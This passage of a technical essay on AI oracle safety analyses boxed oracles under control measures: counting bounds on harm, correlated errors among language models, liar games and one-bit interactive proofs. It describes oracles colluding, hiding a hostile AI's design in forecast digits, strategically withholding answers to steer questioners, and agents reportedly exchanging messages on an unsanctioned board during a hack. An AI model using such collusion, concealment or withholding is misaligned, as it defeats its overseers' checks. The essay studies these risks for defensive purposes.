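The true number will usually be lower, because an oracle can refuse only if it has a solution to withhold. In the honest search that led to 0110, only three of the eight oracles had one.

We can put these numbers into the counting bound on harm. Suppose each fixed pattern of refusals would lead to a harmful answer with a probability of at most one in a million. Then oracles that can choose among 85,401 patterns can cause harm with a probability of at most about 8.5%. If they will accept at most one refusal, the limit falls to about 0.008%. If punishment doesn't deter them at all, the bound doesn't limit the probability of harm.

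The calculation covers only verdicts. A limit of three refusals would offer no protection in Christiano's faster method, because in the example with 2^1,000 solutions, two refusals were enough to give the last oracle 489 bits of freedom in choosing its message.

### Trade between counterfactual oracles

A counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when a random device has erased its message, which seems to make it harder to corrupt. But its reward can still depend on another oracle's message. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn questioners never to respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question.

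Suppose the price of wheat will be $100 if nobody reads a forecast and $90 if somebody does, because farmers respond to it. Each forecast has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being erased before anyone reads it. If the first oracle expects no second attempt, it forecasts $100. If it expects the questioner to consult a second oracle after an erasure, its best forecast is 0.999 × 90 + 0.001 × 100, or $90.01. This defeats the purpose of the design, which was to predict the price when nobody reads a forecast.

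Armstrong later argued that two counterfactual oracles could use this kind of dependence to trade. Each hides the design of a hostile AI in the less important digits of its forecast. When the device erases one forecast, the questioner will almost certainly still read the other and may build the AI it describes. That AI then rewards the oracle whose forecast she never saw by making the price of wheat match it, which doesn't require letting the oracle out of its box.

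The table gives one oracle's expected reward when its own forecast has been erased. Suppose an honest forecast normally earns 0.80 and hiding a design reduces accuracy by 0.01. Suppose also that the questioner is sure to build the hostile AI if she reads its design, and that the AI then gives the full reward of 1 to an oracle that kept to the trade and nothing to one that didn't.

| This oracle's forecast | The other oracle is honest | The other oracle hides a design |
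|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.80 | About 0 |
| Hides a design | 0.79 | About 1 |

Honesty is the best choice for each oracle if it expects the other to be honest, but if each expects the other to hide a design, both do best by hiding one, and they earn more than if both were honest. Building an oracle that considers only causal consequences doesn't remove the danger, because if it can predict that the other oracle has committed to hiding a design, its best response is to hide one too. A questioner may be able to decide how her own oracle reasons, but somebody else may be running the other one.

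The trade can also work backwards in time. Suppose an oracle forecasts a price two days ahead, and a hostile AI is due to appear tomorrow. That AI could make the forecast come true if the oracle's message leads people to build a hostile AI today. An oracle that made a two-day forecast yesterday could then strike the same bargain with today's AI, and so on. Such a chain can make a hostile AI appear earlier, but only if one was going to appear anyway. The chain ends at any date that no oracle's forecast period covers.

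### Removing the incentive to coordinate

The most direct remedy, which Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend for low-bandwidth oracles, is to settle each reward before asking the next question. This fails if the questioner can judge the replies only together. It also fails if she uses one oracle with a reward that covers several questions, since the oracle can then coordinate its own answers.

When episodes overlap, oracles that answer in turn can collude even if they reason only causally, because the second sees what the first has sent. If the questioner asks them simultaneously and keeps them isolated, causal reasoners can't collude this way, but oracles that reason like the identical prisoners may still coordinate. Isolation can also fail. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Wijk,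 Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on a shared, unsanctioned board while they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Christiano suggested giving an oracle goals that depend only on a limited period, or that end with a particular event. If an oracle forecasts only ten minutes ahead, a hostile AI would have to appear and gain control within those ten minutes to reward it. But this limit rules out questions about next year's harvest or the results of a five-year drug trial.

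For counterfactual oracles, one random device could erase either every forecast or none. An oracle could then earn a reward only when nobody had read any of the forecasts, so the wheat forecasters would gain nothing from their trade. This has little downside for the questioner if she runs all the oracles herself. If other people run oracles with separate devices, people can still read those oracles' forecasts when hers are erased.

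A commenter under Christiano's post proposed giving the oracles conflicting goals. Ordinary differences aren't enough, as the example with paperclips and staples shows, because agents that want different things can divide the gains. Two oracles would have nothing to trade only if every gain for one were an equal loss for the other, which is hard to arrange when both would like more power than they have in a box. With three oracles, two could still cooperate at the expense of the third.

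The same commenter suggested asking only questions that have a single answer. If 0110 is the only solution and the fifth oracle withholds it, honest verdicts then lead the search to 1111, which the filter rejects. The oracle can make the search fail this way, but it can't steer the search to a different answer. Listing a number's prime factors in increasing order is one such question. Most design problems aren't, because many designs will meet the same specification.

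Armstrong also proposed changing how a counterfactual oracle reasons. The oracle first assumes that it will send a harmless default message, works out how the other oracle would respond, and then chooses its own best reply to that response. In the wheat example, the other oracle gains nothing by hiding a design if it expects a harmless message, so it is honest. The first oracle's best reply is then to be honest too. The other oracle could pretend that it will hide a design whatever happens, so the first oracle also has to recognise a bluff. Armstrong added that this is a poor way to make decisions in general, and that such an oracle would try to design a successor without the restriction.

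### Refusing to answer at all

An oracle can refuse to answer even when a question has only one acceptable answer. By choosing which questions to refuse, it could influence what people ask next and guide them towards a dangerous plan. A checker wouldn't notice, because the oracle never submits anything false. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a post that proposes using a boxed AI to solve mathematically specified problems, calls this strategic non-cooperation and describes it as a potentially fatal obstacle.

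Suppose engineers would accept any of eight types of battery, so they ask for a design of each type in turn and build the first one they get. An oracle that can design all eight can choose which battery they build by refusing the earlier requests. It can also refuse every request, so it chooses among nine outcomes. This gives it about 3.2 bits of influence, even if each question has only one correct design.

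The post suggests running different AIs on problems of different difficulty and dropping or modifying any that seem to be withholding answers. An AI that solves hard problems but fails at easier ones of the same kind would look suspicious. But the post acknowledges that this isn't completely safe unless people can reliably predict how difficult a problem is, which they often can't do for problems that no human has solved.

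The other suggestion is to fix the plan of questions in advance, including what to ask after each possible response. The oracle can still refuse, but it can't lead the engineers to an unplanned question. They can list all nine outcomes before they start and remove any battery they wouldn't build. They also have to follow the plan even when the replies disappoint them, since each improvised question gives the oracle another choice that they haven't checked.

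Checking every outcome works for eight batteries but not for a search with 80 verdicts, which can have up to 2^80 outcomes. Ambitious research is also hard to plan this way, because people usually decide what to ask next based on what they have learned. The post raises the concern that questioners who commit to a fixed plan may be unable to achieve what they wanted the AI for.

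## How many replies make a combined answer reliable?

An honest mistake can ruin a search as thoroughly as a refusal. Suppose a questioner tries to identify one of 1,024 answers by asking for each of the ten binary digits in its label, and each reply has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, all ten digits will be right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). She can repeat each question, but how much that helps depends on why the replies are wrong.

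### Independent errors

A yes-or-no reply that is always right carries one bit. If it is wrong with probability e, the questioner is still partly uncertain after hearing it. Her remaining uncertainty is

h(e) = e log2(1/e) + (1 − e) log2(1/(1 − e)),

so the reply has a capacity of 1 − h(e) bits. For e = 0.1, h(e) is 0.47 and the capacity is 0.53 bits. To be almost sure of a 10-bit answer, she therefore needs at least 10/0.53 replies, which rounds up to 19.

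An error rate of 10% destroys nearly half the information because she doesn't know which replies are wrong. If the oracle replied "don't know" in those cases instead, each reply would carry 0.9 bits on average and the minimum would fall to 12 replies. But allowing a third reply, like allowing silence, also lets a dishonest oracle send more information.

Shannon proved in 1948 that well-designed codes can come close to the capacity limit for long messages. The simplest method for short messages is to repeat each question and take the majority reply, but this uses many more replies.

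| Times she asks for each digit | Total replies | Chance that all ten digits are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 35% |
| 3 | 30 | 75% |
| 5 | 50 | 92% |
| 7 | 70 | 97% |

Majority voting can produce good advice even from poor advisers. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem showing that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority's accuracy is as follows:

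| Independent voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 21 | 97.4% |
| 101 | 99.999% |

Among 101 voters, about 30 will usually be wrong, give or take 5. A wrong majority needs at least 51 errors, which happens about 13 times in a million. If the voters are right less than half the time, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

### The effective number of votes

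If two copies of a program have learned the same false fact, both will repeat it. The correlation between two voters' errors, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both voters are always wrong on the same questions.

Let p be each voter's chance of being right. Score a correct vote as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so that a single vote has variance p(1 − p). Two votes have covariance ρp(1 − p), and n voters form n(n − 1) ordered pairs. As *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) sets out, the number of correct votes then has variance

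p(1 − p) · [n + n(n − 1)ρ].

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of correct votes, p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. For independent voters it would be p(1 − p)/n. The correlated group's share therefore varies as much as that of a smaller independent group, whose size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.2, 11 voters count as 3.7 independent voters, 101 as about 4.8, and 1,001 as 4.98. Adding more voters can never raise this effective number above 1/ρ, which is 5.

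This formula describes how much the vote share varies but doesn't determine how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) explains the difference. If what the voters have in common never pushes their accuracy on a question below one half, the majority of a large enough group is still right, and correlation only increases the number of voters needed. If it does push their accuracy below one half on some questions, some error remains no matter how many voters are added.

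Two groups with the same average accuracy and the same correlation can therefore perform very differently. In the first group, every voter answers the same 32% of the questions correctly and has a 56% chance of being right on each of the others. In the second, a shared misconception leaves each voter with only a 10% chance of being right on about one question in ten, and each has a 77% chance on the rest.

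| | Hard questions | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a voter | 70% | 70% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy of 101 voters | 92% | 90% |
| Accuracy of 1,001 voters | Over 99.9% | 90% |

Requiring more than a simple majority can help when a false "yes" does more harm than a false "no". *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the votes of 28 language models on four tasks to choose such thresholds, and finds that shared errors can change which threshold is best. But a higher threshold does not help against a strong misconception. In the second group, about 91 of the 101 voters give the same wrong answer to a bad question, so a rule requiring 80 votes would still accept it.

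Unanimity is weaker evidence when advisers tend to make the same mistakes. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, all of them will be wrong on about one question in 20 million. In simulations, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) finds that this rises to about one in 2,000 with a correlation setting of 0.2 and one in 67 with a setting of 0.5.

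### How often do language models make the same mistake?

Language models are the closest existing thing to a supply of different oracles. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much the models' errors overlap, using answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

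These agreement rates can't go into the formula as ρ, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. Kohli (2026) measured ρ itself in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, Kohli took the most common label among 100 human annotators as the correct one. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent voters.

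The nine models' majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, independent voters with the models' error rates on easier and harder pairs would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The result isn't explained by people disagreeing about the correct label for some ambiguous pairs, because on a separate task with fixed correct answers, the nine models counted as only 1.99 independent voters.

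The problem seems to persist in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses to a prompt was better. Ten judges, made by giving five small open models two styles of prompt each, had an average correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but also more correlated, at 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

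Repeating a question to one model helps even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Thirty estimates from a typical model counted as about 1.08 independent ones, while thirty from different models counted as 1.65. A model's repeated guesses varied around its own mistaken central value, so averaging them only gave a more precise estimate of that mistaken value.

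| Group | Votes or estimates | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's judges | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Small open models as judges | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Estimates from different small models | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| Repeated estimates from one small model | 30 | about 0.92 | 1.08 |

A vote can still be worthwhile when the effective number of voters is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked product data for online shops. With a correlation of 0.36, the panel counted as only 2.6 voters, yet it outperformed every member. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of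 the time on average.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't reliably help either. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best models failed on the same hard items. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83 by combining strong models with weak ones, but the mixed panel's majority was right less often (91.5% of the time) than the majority of the three strong models alone (93.3%).

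Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better sign of independence. They measured how differently 38 models organised their text by testing how well pairs of responses compressed together. The most dissimilar pairs of models had about half as many shared wrong answers beyond chance as the most similar pairs. They didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a vote more accurate.

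Pairwise correlation also may not show how often every oracle is wrong at once, which is the worst case. Suppose three oracles are each wrong half the time. In one group, four outcomes are equally likely: only the first is wrong, only the second, only the third, or all three. In another group, four different outcomes are equally likely: none is wrong, only the first and second are, only the first and third are, or only the second and third are. The correlation between any two oracles is zero in both groups, but all three are wrong together a quarter of the time in the first group and never in the second.

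*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures how often it matters. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). Predictions based on the pairwise correlations gave a little over 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A method that only selects one of the models' answers can at best be right on the problems that at least one model solved.

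### Twenty questions with a liar

An oracle that lies on purpose can put its errors where they do the most damage. Mathematicians have studied this problem as the Rényi–Ulam game, which Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam proposed independently. One player thinks of a number and the other tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. The first player may lie up to a fixed number of times.

Without lies, 20 yes-or-no questions are enough to find one number in a million, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. Nineteen are too few, because 2^19 is 524,288.

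Now allow one lie in q questions. Each number can produce q + 1 different sequences of replies, one with no lie and one for a lie at each of the q places. If two numbers could produce the same sequence, the questioner wouldn't be able to tell them apart. So n numbers need n(q + 1) separate sequences, and only 2^q exist:

n ≤ 2^q / (q + 1).

For q = 24 the right side is about 671,000, which is too small for a million numbers. For q = 25 it is about 1,290,000, so the questioner needs at least 25 questions.

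Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 replies are enough to find the number even if one is a lie. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof with an explicit strategy. The questioner first asks for the number's 20 binary digits. One number, M, fits all the replies, and 20 others fit all but one. If the answer is M, the lie may still come in any of the last five replies or not at all, which gives six possibilities. If the answer is one of the other 20, the lie has already been told and the last five replies must be true, which gives one possibility for each number. That makes 26 possibilities in total, and five replies can distinguish 32.

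She then asks whether the number is in a group containing M and 11 of the other 20.

- If the reply is "no", either M is the answer and this reply was the lie, or the answer is one of the nine numbers outside the group. The remaining replies must be true, so four questions easily separate the ten candidates.
- If the reply is "yes", M and the 11 others remain. M now has five possible sequences and each of the others has one, which makes 16, exactly what four replies can distinguish. She repeats the method with M and four of the 11.

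One lie therefore costs five extra questions. Asking for each digit twice, and a third time after a contradiction, would take up to 41.

A questioner can also guard against a lie with questions fixed in advance. In an example from Theorem of the Day, a website of short mathematical expositions, seven fixed questions identify one of 16 numbers despite one lie. The questioner can use four of them to ask for the number's binary digits a, b, c and d. She uses the other three as checks, asking whether there is an odd number of 1s among a, b and d, among a, c and d, and among b, c and d. If only one check disagrees with the digits she was given, the reply to that check was the lie. If two disagree, the lie was about the digit that appears in both of them but not in the third. If all three disagree, the lie was about d.

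The same counting argument works for more lies. *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (2023) gives the general form, which replaces q + 1 with the number of ways to place up to the permitted number of lies among the q replies. For a million numbers, this means at least 29 questions if up to two replies may be lies, and at least 33 if up to three may be. The previous section used the same formula to count the patterns a group of oracles can produce with a limited number of refusals.

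### What fraction of lies can a questioner tolerate?

A longer search gives a liar more opportunities to lie, so limiting the fraction of lies may be more realistic than limiting their number. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, proved that the questioner's prospects change abruptly at a threshold fraction that depends on the rules.

| Rule | Threshold |
|---|---|
| At no point may lies exceed the fraction r of the replies so far | 1/2 |
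| Lies may not exceed the fraction r of all the replies by the end | 1/3 |
| The same final limit, but the liar sees every question before replying | 1/4 |

Below the threshold, the questioner can always find the answer, and the number of questions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. Above it, no number of questions guarantees success.

The first rule is the most favourable to her because it prevents the liar from saving up lies. For instance, if r is below 1/2, the first two replies must be true.

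An example with three candidates shows why the threshold is 1/3. Suppose the liar may lie in 10 of 30 replies. Any useful question separates one candidate from the other two. If the liar always gives the reply that fits the pair, each reply contradicts only one candidate, and is a lie only if that candidate is correct. Once a candidate has been contradicted more than 10 times, it is ruled out, and the liar then keeps the contradictions of the other two as even as possible. Those two share at most 19 contradictions, so neither needs more than 10 lies. Both are still possible after 30 questions.

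If the questions are fixed in advance and there are many candidate answers, at least two candidates will have honest replies that differ in at most about half the places. A liar who changes half of the differing replies, or about a quarter of all replies, can make those two candidates indistinguishable. Putting all the questions to isolated oracles at once makes some forms of collusion harder, but the questioner can no longer choose questions based on earlier replies, so she can guarantee success against fewer lies.

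### When all the oracles lie together

These results all assume a limit on the number of lies, but voting does not create one. If the oracles coordinate, they can all give the same false reply. In the formula for the effective number of votes, this corresponds to ρ = 1, so any number of oracles counts as one voter.

Suppose the questioner thinks there is a 1% chance that her 101 oracles are lying together, and that otherwise each is independently right 70% of the time. If they aren't colluding, the majority answer will be wrong about 13 times in a million, but the possibility of collusion keeps her total chance of a wrong answer at about 1%. Adding another thousand oracles wouldn't reduce it unless she had reason to think that some of them wouldn't collude with the rest.

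The pattern of votes won't expose lying oracles that know what she expects, because they can arrange a vote of 71 to 30, which looks exactly like honest disagreement. A vote of 101 to 0 should still make her suspicious, since independent oracles of this accuracy would almost never agree unanimously.

If the questioner can check the answer, one honest oracle may be enough. If she wants a password, for example, she could try each suggestion in turn. On the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, far more often than the majority was. A questioner who could always recognise a correct answer could have matched that rate. When she can't check the answer directly, she may still be able to ask for a proof, which the next section considers.

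### Testing untrusted advice with chess

Chess offers a safe way to study advice that a player can't fully check. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes training two kinds of chess oracle, both much stronger than the player they advise. One is trained to help the player win and the other to make the player lose. The player knows the probability of getting each kind but not which one is advising them.

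One proposal is to train the player and the two oracles together through self-play, against an opponent trained separately by playing itself. Before each move, the player would choose a move unaided, then hear the advice and either keep that move or switch to one the oracle suggested. Researchers could then find out how likely the oracle must be to be friendly for the player to benefit from listening, and whether longer messages or the chance to ask questions make a difference.

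In the simplest case, a player who knows nothing should often listen to an oracle that is probably hostile. Suppose a prize is behind one of N doors and only the oracle knows which. A player who ignores the oracle wins with probability 1/N, so following its advice is better if it has more than a 1/N chance of being friendly. With 1,024 doors, a chance of just over 0.1% is enough. This holds only because the wrong doors are all equally harmless, since a hostile oracle would choose a door with a bomb behind it if there were one.

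In chess, a hostile oracle has to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly later. It might begin with strong moves to gain trust, but these could give the player a winning position. The best move may look strange to a weaker player, and a hostile oracle can copy any explanation a friendly one gives, so the friendly oracle may have to recommend a slightly worse move that the player can understand. Miller and colleagues also suggested letting both oracles advise the player at once, without revealing which advice came from which, and having the hostile one supply more of it. The two oracles could also debate their recommendations in front of the player.

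Volunteers later tried a version with human advisers. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a player faced the chess program Komodo 12 with one honest adviser and two deceptive ones. Someone else had assigned the roles at random and told the advisers privately. The deceivers had two of the three votes, so the player couldn't rely on a majority and had to judge the advisers' arguments.

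A single game of this kind proves little, whoever wins. A player may lose because of bad advice or because the program is stronger. To tell which, the organisers would need many games, including some with no advice and some with only honest advisers. Human deceivers are also a weak test, because they are much closer to the player's level than the oracles in the original proposal.

### Repetition gives coordinating oracles more capacity

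Extra replies help protect a questioner from mistakes, but they also give coordinating oracles more ways to influence her. Suppose a random pattern of yes-or-no replies would lead to disaster one time in a million. With ten replies, the counting bound limits the risk to about 0.1%. With the 19 replies she needs to correct for a 10% error rate, the limit rises to 52%. With the 50 replies that give her a 92% chance of getting all ten digits right, it exceeds 100%, so the bound no longer restricts the risk.

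Adding voters improves reliability less when they share errors. With an error correlation of ρ = 0.2, going from 11 voters to 101 adds 90 bits of capacity but only 1.1 effective votes. Three models as closely correlated as the strongest models Hossain and colleagues tested count as 1.41 voters, and any number of such models would count as less than 1.8.

She can avoid most of the extra exposure if a simple program collects the replies and releases only the result. A vote of 101 oracles then gives her one bit, and Ulam's 25 replies give her one number out of a million. The program must also choose any follow-up questions, using rules she fixed beforehand.

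If the program releases only the result, however, she can't tell a vote of 51 to 50 from one of 90 to 11, although the first should leave her much less confident. If the program also reports whether the majority was narrow or wide, she could receive four different messages instead of two, and coordinating oracles could send her two bits instead of one. Even if she sees only the result, oracles that control a majority of the votes can decide it.

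## What can an untrusted oracle prove with a few bits?

Voting doesn't help if all the oracles are lying together, but a proof doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Christiano's filter checks written proofs, which may be millions of digits long, and can't confirm a "no". A filter can do more if it questions the oracle and tosses coins that the oracle can't see.

Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002), in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, credit the idea to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, who wanted to capture the most general way to check the claims of a more powerful party. The prover, here the oracle, may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier, here the filter, is an ordinary program that can make random choices and must finish in a reasonable time.

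Two numbers describe how well a proof works. Completeness is the probability that the filter accepts a true claim when the oracle cooperates. Soundness error is the highest probability with which any oracle can make the filter accept a false claim.

The counting bound on harm depends on how many bits the filter sends to the questioner, not on how many the oracle sends to the filter. If the filter reports only whether it accepted the proof, the questioner receives one bit, even if the oracle sent the filter a billion.

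There are still good reasons to keep the oracle's messages to the filter short. A program that accepts only a 0 or a 1 is much easier to make safe than one that reads long messages. And if the questioner has no filter she trusts, she may have to conduct the exchange herself and read every bit the oracle sends.

### A proof made of guesses

Suppose the questioner has diagrams of two computer networks, A and B, each with thousands of machines, and wants to know whether the networks are really different or B is just A with the machines numbered in another order. The oracle can prove they are the same by listing which machine in A corresponds to which in B, but if they are different, no such list exists. *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication* (Goldreich and Håstad, 1997) mentions that nobody knew of a general form of short written proof that two networks differ.

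However, the oracle can prove that the networks are different by sending one bit at a time:

1. The filter tosses a coin in secret to choose A or B.
2. It renumbers the machines in the chosen diagram at random and sends the result to the oracle.
3. The oracle replies with one bit, saying which diagram the filter chose.
4. The filter compares the reply with its coin.

If the networks are different, an oracle with enough computing power always gives the right reply. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of A looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B, so the oracle can only guess and is right half the time. It will get 20 rounds right by luck about once in a million attempts (1 in 2^20).

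The same method works for an arithmetic problem small enough to check by hand. A square number that isn't a multiple of 7 always leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7. Suppose the oracle claims that some number x is not one of these remainders. The filter secretly picks a number r from 1 to 6, calculates either r² or x·r², and sends the oracle the remainder after dividing the result by 7. The oracle has to say which of the two the filter calculated.

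| x | Possible remainders of r² | Possible remainders of x·r² | Oracle's best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the claim is true) | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 100% |
| 2 (the claim is false) | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 50% |

When the filter uses 7, anyone can answer the question by division, without an oracle. But if the filter uses a product of two large primes, and nobody outside the box knows the primes, the question is often very hard. Goldreich and colleagues list it among the problems that have one-bit proofs but that researchers widely believe no efficient program can solve.

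Both proofs fail if the oracle can learn the result of the coin toss. The filter might use a random-number generator that the oracle can predict, or take slightly longer to shuffle A than B. Either flaw would let the oracle pass every round with a false claim. A box built only to stop information from getting out might not prevent this, because the information leaks from the filter to the oracle.

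If the coin stays secret, the oracle has almost no room for a hidden message, because the filter already knows which reply is right. From 20 right replies, the questioner learns only that the oracle was able to give them. Wrong replies are more dangerous, because if she could see which of the 20 were wrong, the oracle could choose among about a million patterns. The filter should therefore report only whether the oracle passed.

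She should also limit the number of attempts. With 1,000 attempts at a 20-round proof, an oracle has about a 0.1% chance of getting a false claim accepted. Using 40 rounds reduces this to about one in a billion.

### Distributions that overlap

In the examples so far, the two kinds of message were either identical or completely different. In general they may overlap. The statistical distance between two distributions X and Y is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

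δ = max over S of |P(X in S) − P(Y in S)|.

If the filter picks one of the two programs at random and sends the oracle a sample of its output, the oracle's best chance of naming the right program is 1/2 + δ/2. Suppose one program prints "heads" 50% of the time and the other prints it 80% of the time, so δ is 0.3. The oracle does best by naming the second program when it sees "heads" and the first when it sees "tails", which makes it right 65% of the time.

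In a standard problem called Statistical Difference, the questioner has two programs that produce random outputs. She knows that the distance between their distributions is either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3, and wants to know which. Running the programs may not help, because they may have so many possible outputs that she never sees one twice. If she picks a program at random and shows the oracle an output from it, the oracle can identify the program at least 83% of the time if the distance is large, and at most 67% if it is small. If the filter runs 400 rounds and requires 300 right replies, it will accept a false claim that the distance is large less than once in 1,000 attempts, and will reject a true one even more rarely.

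Statistical Difference represents a class of problems called SZK, for statistical zero knowledge. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* describes the original definition, under which the verifier becomes convinced of the answer but learns nothing else. Amit Sahai and Salil Vadhan later showed that a problem belongs to SZK exactly when a program can convert it into Statistical Difference. Problems in SZK include comparing two networks and estimating the shortest distance between points in a regular grid with many dimensions, which is important in cryptography.

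SZK also contains BPP, the class of problems that an ordinary program using random numbers can solve reliably in a reasonable time. *Quantum distinguishing complexity, zero-error algorithms, and statistical zero knowledge* (2019) points out that the verifier can solve these problems without consulting the prover.

### Exactly what one bit can prove

Goldreich and colleagues proved that an oracle that sends one bit, to a filter with secret coins, can prove exactly the claims in SZK. Their result holds if the completeness c and the soundness error s satisfy

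c² > s > c/2.

If completeness is 90%, for example, the soundness error must be between 45% and 81%.

The lower limit holds because the filter can guess the oracle's bit by tossing a coin. The guess matches a cooperative oracle's reply half the time, so the filter accepts a true claim with probability at least c/2. If it accepts false claims less often than that, it can tell true claims from false ones without the oracle by repeating the trial many times, so the problem is in BPP.

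The same reasoning applies to longer proofs. Randomly guessed bits match all k bits from a cooperative oracle with probability 2^−k, so for a problem outside BPP, a short proof can't have a soundness error much below 2^−k. A questioner who wants an error of one in a million therefore needs about 20 bits from the oracle, as in the proof about the networks.

Goldreich and colleagues show that every one-bit proof can be converted into a guessing game. In the simplest case, the filter sends a message y and accepts only one reply, which depends on its secret coin flips. Pairing y with the right reply gives one distribution, and pairing it with the wrong reply gives another. The two are identical if y gives the oracle no clue to the right reply, and they don't overlap if y reveals it completely. The statistical distance between them is 2p − 1, where p is the oracle's best chance of being accepted.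 Deciding whether the oracle can convince the filter is therefore the same as deciding whether the two distributions are far apart.

The upper limit, c² > s, came from Sahai and Vadhan's method for processing two distributions so that a large distance between them becomes almost 1 and a small one almost 0. The method worked only if the square of the larger distance exceeded the smaller. For example, it couldn't separate 0.9 from 0.85, because 0.9² is 0.81.

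*On quantum interactive proofs with a laconic prover* (Hu and Liu, 2026) removes this restriction. It shows that one-bit proofs are in SZK whenever completeness exceeds the soundness error by a constant, however small. The gap may even shrink in proportion to one over the logarithm of the question's length.

They mix the two distributions in various proportions and measure how much information one sample from each mixture gives about which distribution it came from. By adding some of these measurements and subtracting others, they can approximate the statistical distance as closely as they like. Each measurement is a difference between entropies, and researchers already knew that SZK contains the problem of comparing entropies.

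The weights in the sum grow exponentially as the approximation gets more precise, so the method fails for much smaller gaps. Hu and Liu leave those cases open. They also prove a parallel result for filters that run on quantum computers. Their paper is only weeks old, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

An oracle can also prove the opposite claim with one-bit replies, because SZK is closed under complement. This means that if a question belongs to SZK, so does the question with "yes" and "no" exchanged. The oracle can therefore prove either that two networks are different or that they are the same. It can also prove that two distributions are close, although the guessing game seems suited only to showing that they are far apart.

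### Short proofs without secret coins

If the filter reveals its coin tosses as it makes them, a few bits from the oracle prove nothing that the filter couldn't have worked out alone. Goldreich and Håstad showed this for proofs that have a fixed number of rounds and use O(log n) bits from the oracle, which means at most proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, n. If the limit is 2 log2 n bits, for instance, the oracle can send 20 bits about a 1,024-bit question, and only two more if the question is twice as long.

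The argument treats the exchange as a game in which the oracle picks the replies that give it the best chance of being accepted, and the filter picks its messages at random. A program can calculate the oracle's best chance by working backwards from the end of the game, as a chess program does. It can't consider every message the filter might send, but a random sample gives a good estimate. It can try every reply the oracle might give, because the oracle has only a few bits.

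Suppose 100 sampled messages per turn are enough and the oracle sends ten bits in total. If it sends them in one reply, the program must consider about 100,000 cases (100 × 1,024). If it sends two bits in each of five replies, the number of cases rises to about 10 trillion ((100 × 4)^5). The result therefore depends on the number of rounds as well as the number of bits.

The method fails when the coin tosses are secret. To work out the best reply to a shuffled diagram, the program would have to know which tosses could have produced it. That means finding out whether the diagram came from A or B, which is what the questioner wanted the oracle to determine.

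*Quantum distinguishing complexity, zero-error algorithms, and statistical zero knowledge* notes that every problem in SZK also has a proof with public coins. But Goldreich and Håstad's result implies that with public coins, the oracle has to send longer messages unless the problem is in BPP.

### Why a few bits can't replace a written proof

Christiano wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof of a given length. Such questions belong to NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in a reasonable time. They are also NP-complete, which means that an efficient method for solving any one of these problems could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently.

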